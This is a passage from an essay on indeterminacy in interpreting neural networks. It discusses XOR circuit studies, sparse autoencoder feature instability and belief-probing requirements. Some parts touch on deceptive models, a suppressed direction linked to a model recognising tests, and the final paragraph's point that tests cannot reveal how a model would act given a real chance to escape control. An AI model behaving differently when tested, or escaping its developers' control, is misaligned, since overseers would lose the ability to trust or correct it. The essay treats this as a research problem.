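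More generally, use is hard to test because behaviour depends on goals as well as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, but would use them differently. A researcher therefore needs some idea of the model's goals, which is the same difficulty as in the example of Karl's umbrella.

A direction could do well on all four requirements and still represent only what educated people would say, like the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The requirements rule out many bad candidates, but they could leave more than one, or none. If none are left, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

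### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Indeterminacy also appears in networks far too simple to have beliefs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search thoroughly for explanations of how it worked.

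A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could work out "A or B" and "not both", and output 1 when both of these are true. Or it could work out "A only" and "B only", and output 1 when either is true. The two methods give the same output for every input.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
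| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the network's task when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A simplified example shows how one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds A and B, so that its value is 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four rows of the table. If every value above 0.5 counts as "yes", the neuron computes "A or B". If only values above 1.5 count, it computes "A and B". The neuron's values give no reason to choose one cut-off over the other.

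The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two methods of computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that corresponded to the steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the method, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so even these interventions did not single out one explanation.

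Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network can contain redundant circuits that would each do the job alone, in which case several explanations are correct at once. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four functions brought no clear further reduction. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from large language models, so the problem might not carry over. But they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why.

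### Dictionaries that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem in real language models. The features they learn depend partly on the random values their weights have before training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting values. They paired up the features from two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions were similar enough. Only 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model.

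Some of the features that weren't shared were still meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. That description predicted the feature's activity well, but the other autoencoder had no close equivalent. An investigator could therefore miss an interpretable feature because of the autoencoder's random start. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

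Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than these percentages make it seem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features appeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, mostly responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they were active less often.

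The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could map a field using axes at different angles and still locate the same tree. For some features, then, it may be a mistake to ask which dictionary is right.

Stability also depends on how researchers set up an autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at the sparsest of three settings, 56% at the middle one, and almost none at the least sparse. It also reports that a single training run was enough to predict fairly well which features were stable. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, argues that careful design and training can make features highly consistent.

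Consistency would make the tool more reliable, but it wouldn't prove that the dictionary matches the concepts the model uses. Consistent results can share the same error, just as maps that use the same projection can all show Greenland as large as Africa.

### Is AI a special case?

Quine and Davidson were writing about people, so this indeterminacy isn't peculiar to interpretability. People ascribe beliefs to one another without refuting either philosopher. Méloux and colleagues point out that even physics has such rival accounts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

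Language models are harder to interpret than people in some respects. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models don't share our evolutionary or cultural history, and it isn't clear that they have preferences. An interpreter can therefore assume much less about a model than about a person. But models are much easier to experiment on.

Some researchers are more optimistic about finding the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If so, an interpretation can be correct, even if current tests can't identify the correct one. But they also argue that the field's success depends on a further principle they call explanatory optimism, which they describe as a conjecture. Barez and colleagues list how interpretation relates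 to truth among the field's open problems.

### How much the indeterminacy matters in practice

Davidson thought that indeterminacy was often harmless, and compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but the facts are the same. Two dictionaries that describe the same region of activation space with different features may also differ harmlessly. If both lead to the same predictions about what the model will do, a developer can use either.

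Other disagreements are harmful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one reporter that reads what the predictor represents and another that simulates a person. After a theft, the two give different answers about whether the diamond is there. But that question has a right answer, which more evidence could reveal.

A developer making a practical claim therefore needs to ask whether the remaining interpretations predict different behaviour. A direction like those Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might represent the belief that the model is being tested, the recognition of a familiar format, or the idea of fiction. If the developer only wants to know whether the model's good behaviour on certain tests depends on that direction, she doesn't have to choose between the three descriptions. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic stance, in which an explanation only needs to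 support prediction and control.

The choice of description matters again when she wants to predict what the model will do in other situations. If the direction represents fiction, it should be active when a user asks for help with a novel, even though nobody is testing the model. If it represents being tested, it should be active for a plain exam question with no story in it. She can run both cases and discard whichever description fails, without needing the model to say what it believes.

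Tests can decide between two interpretations only in situations that a developer can create. Two interpretations might make the same predictions for every test anyone has run, but different predictions about what the model would do if it had a real chance to escape its developer's control. Nobody can safely run that test, and a simulation helps only if the model responds to it as it would to a real chance. Until someone finds a safer case in which the predictions differ, the developer has to choose on other grounds, such as simplicity or charity. Charity means preferring the interpretation that makes the model more like us, which may be the wrong choice for an unusual model.
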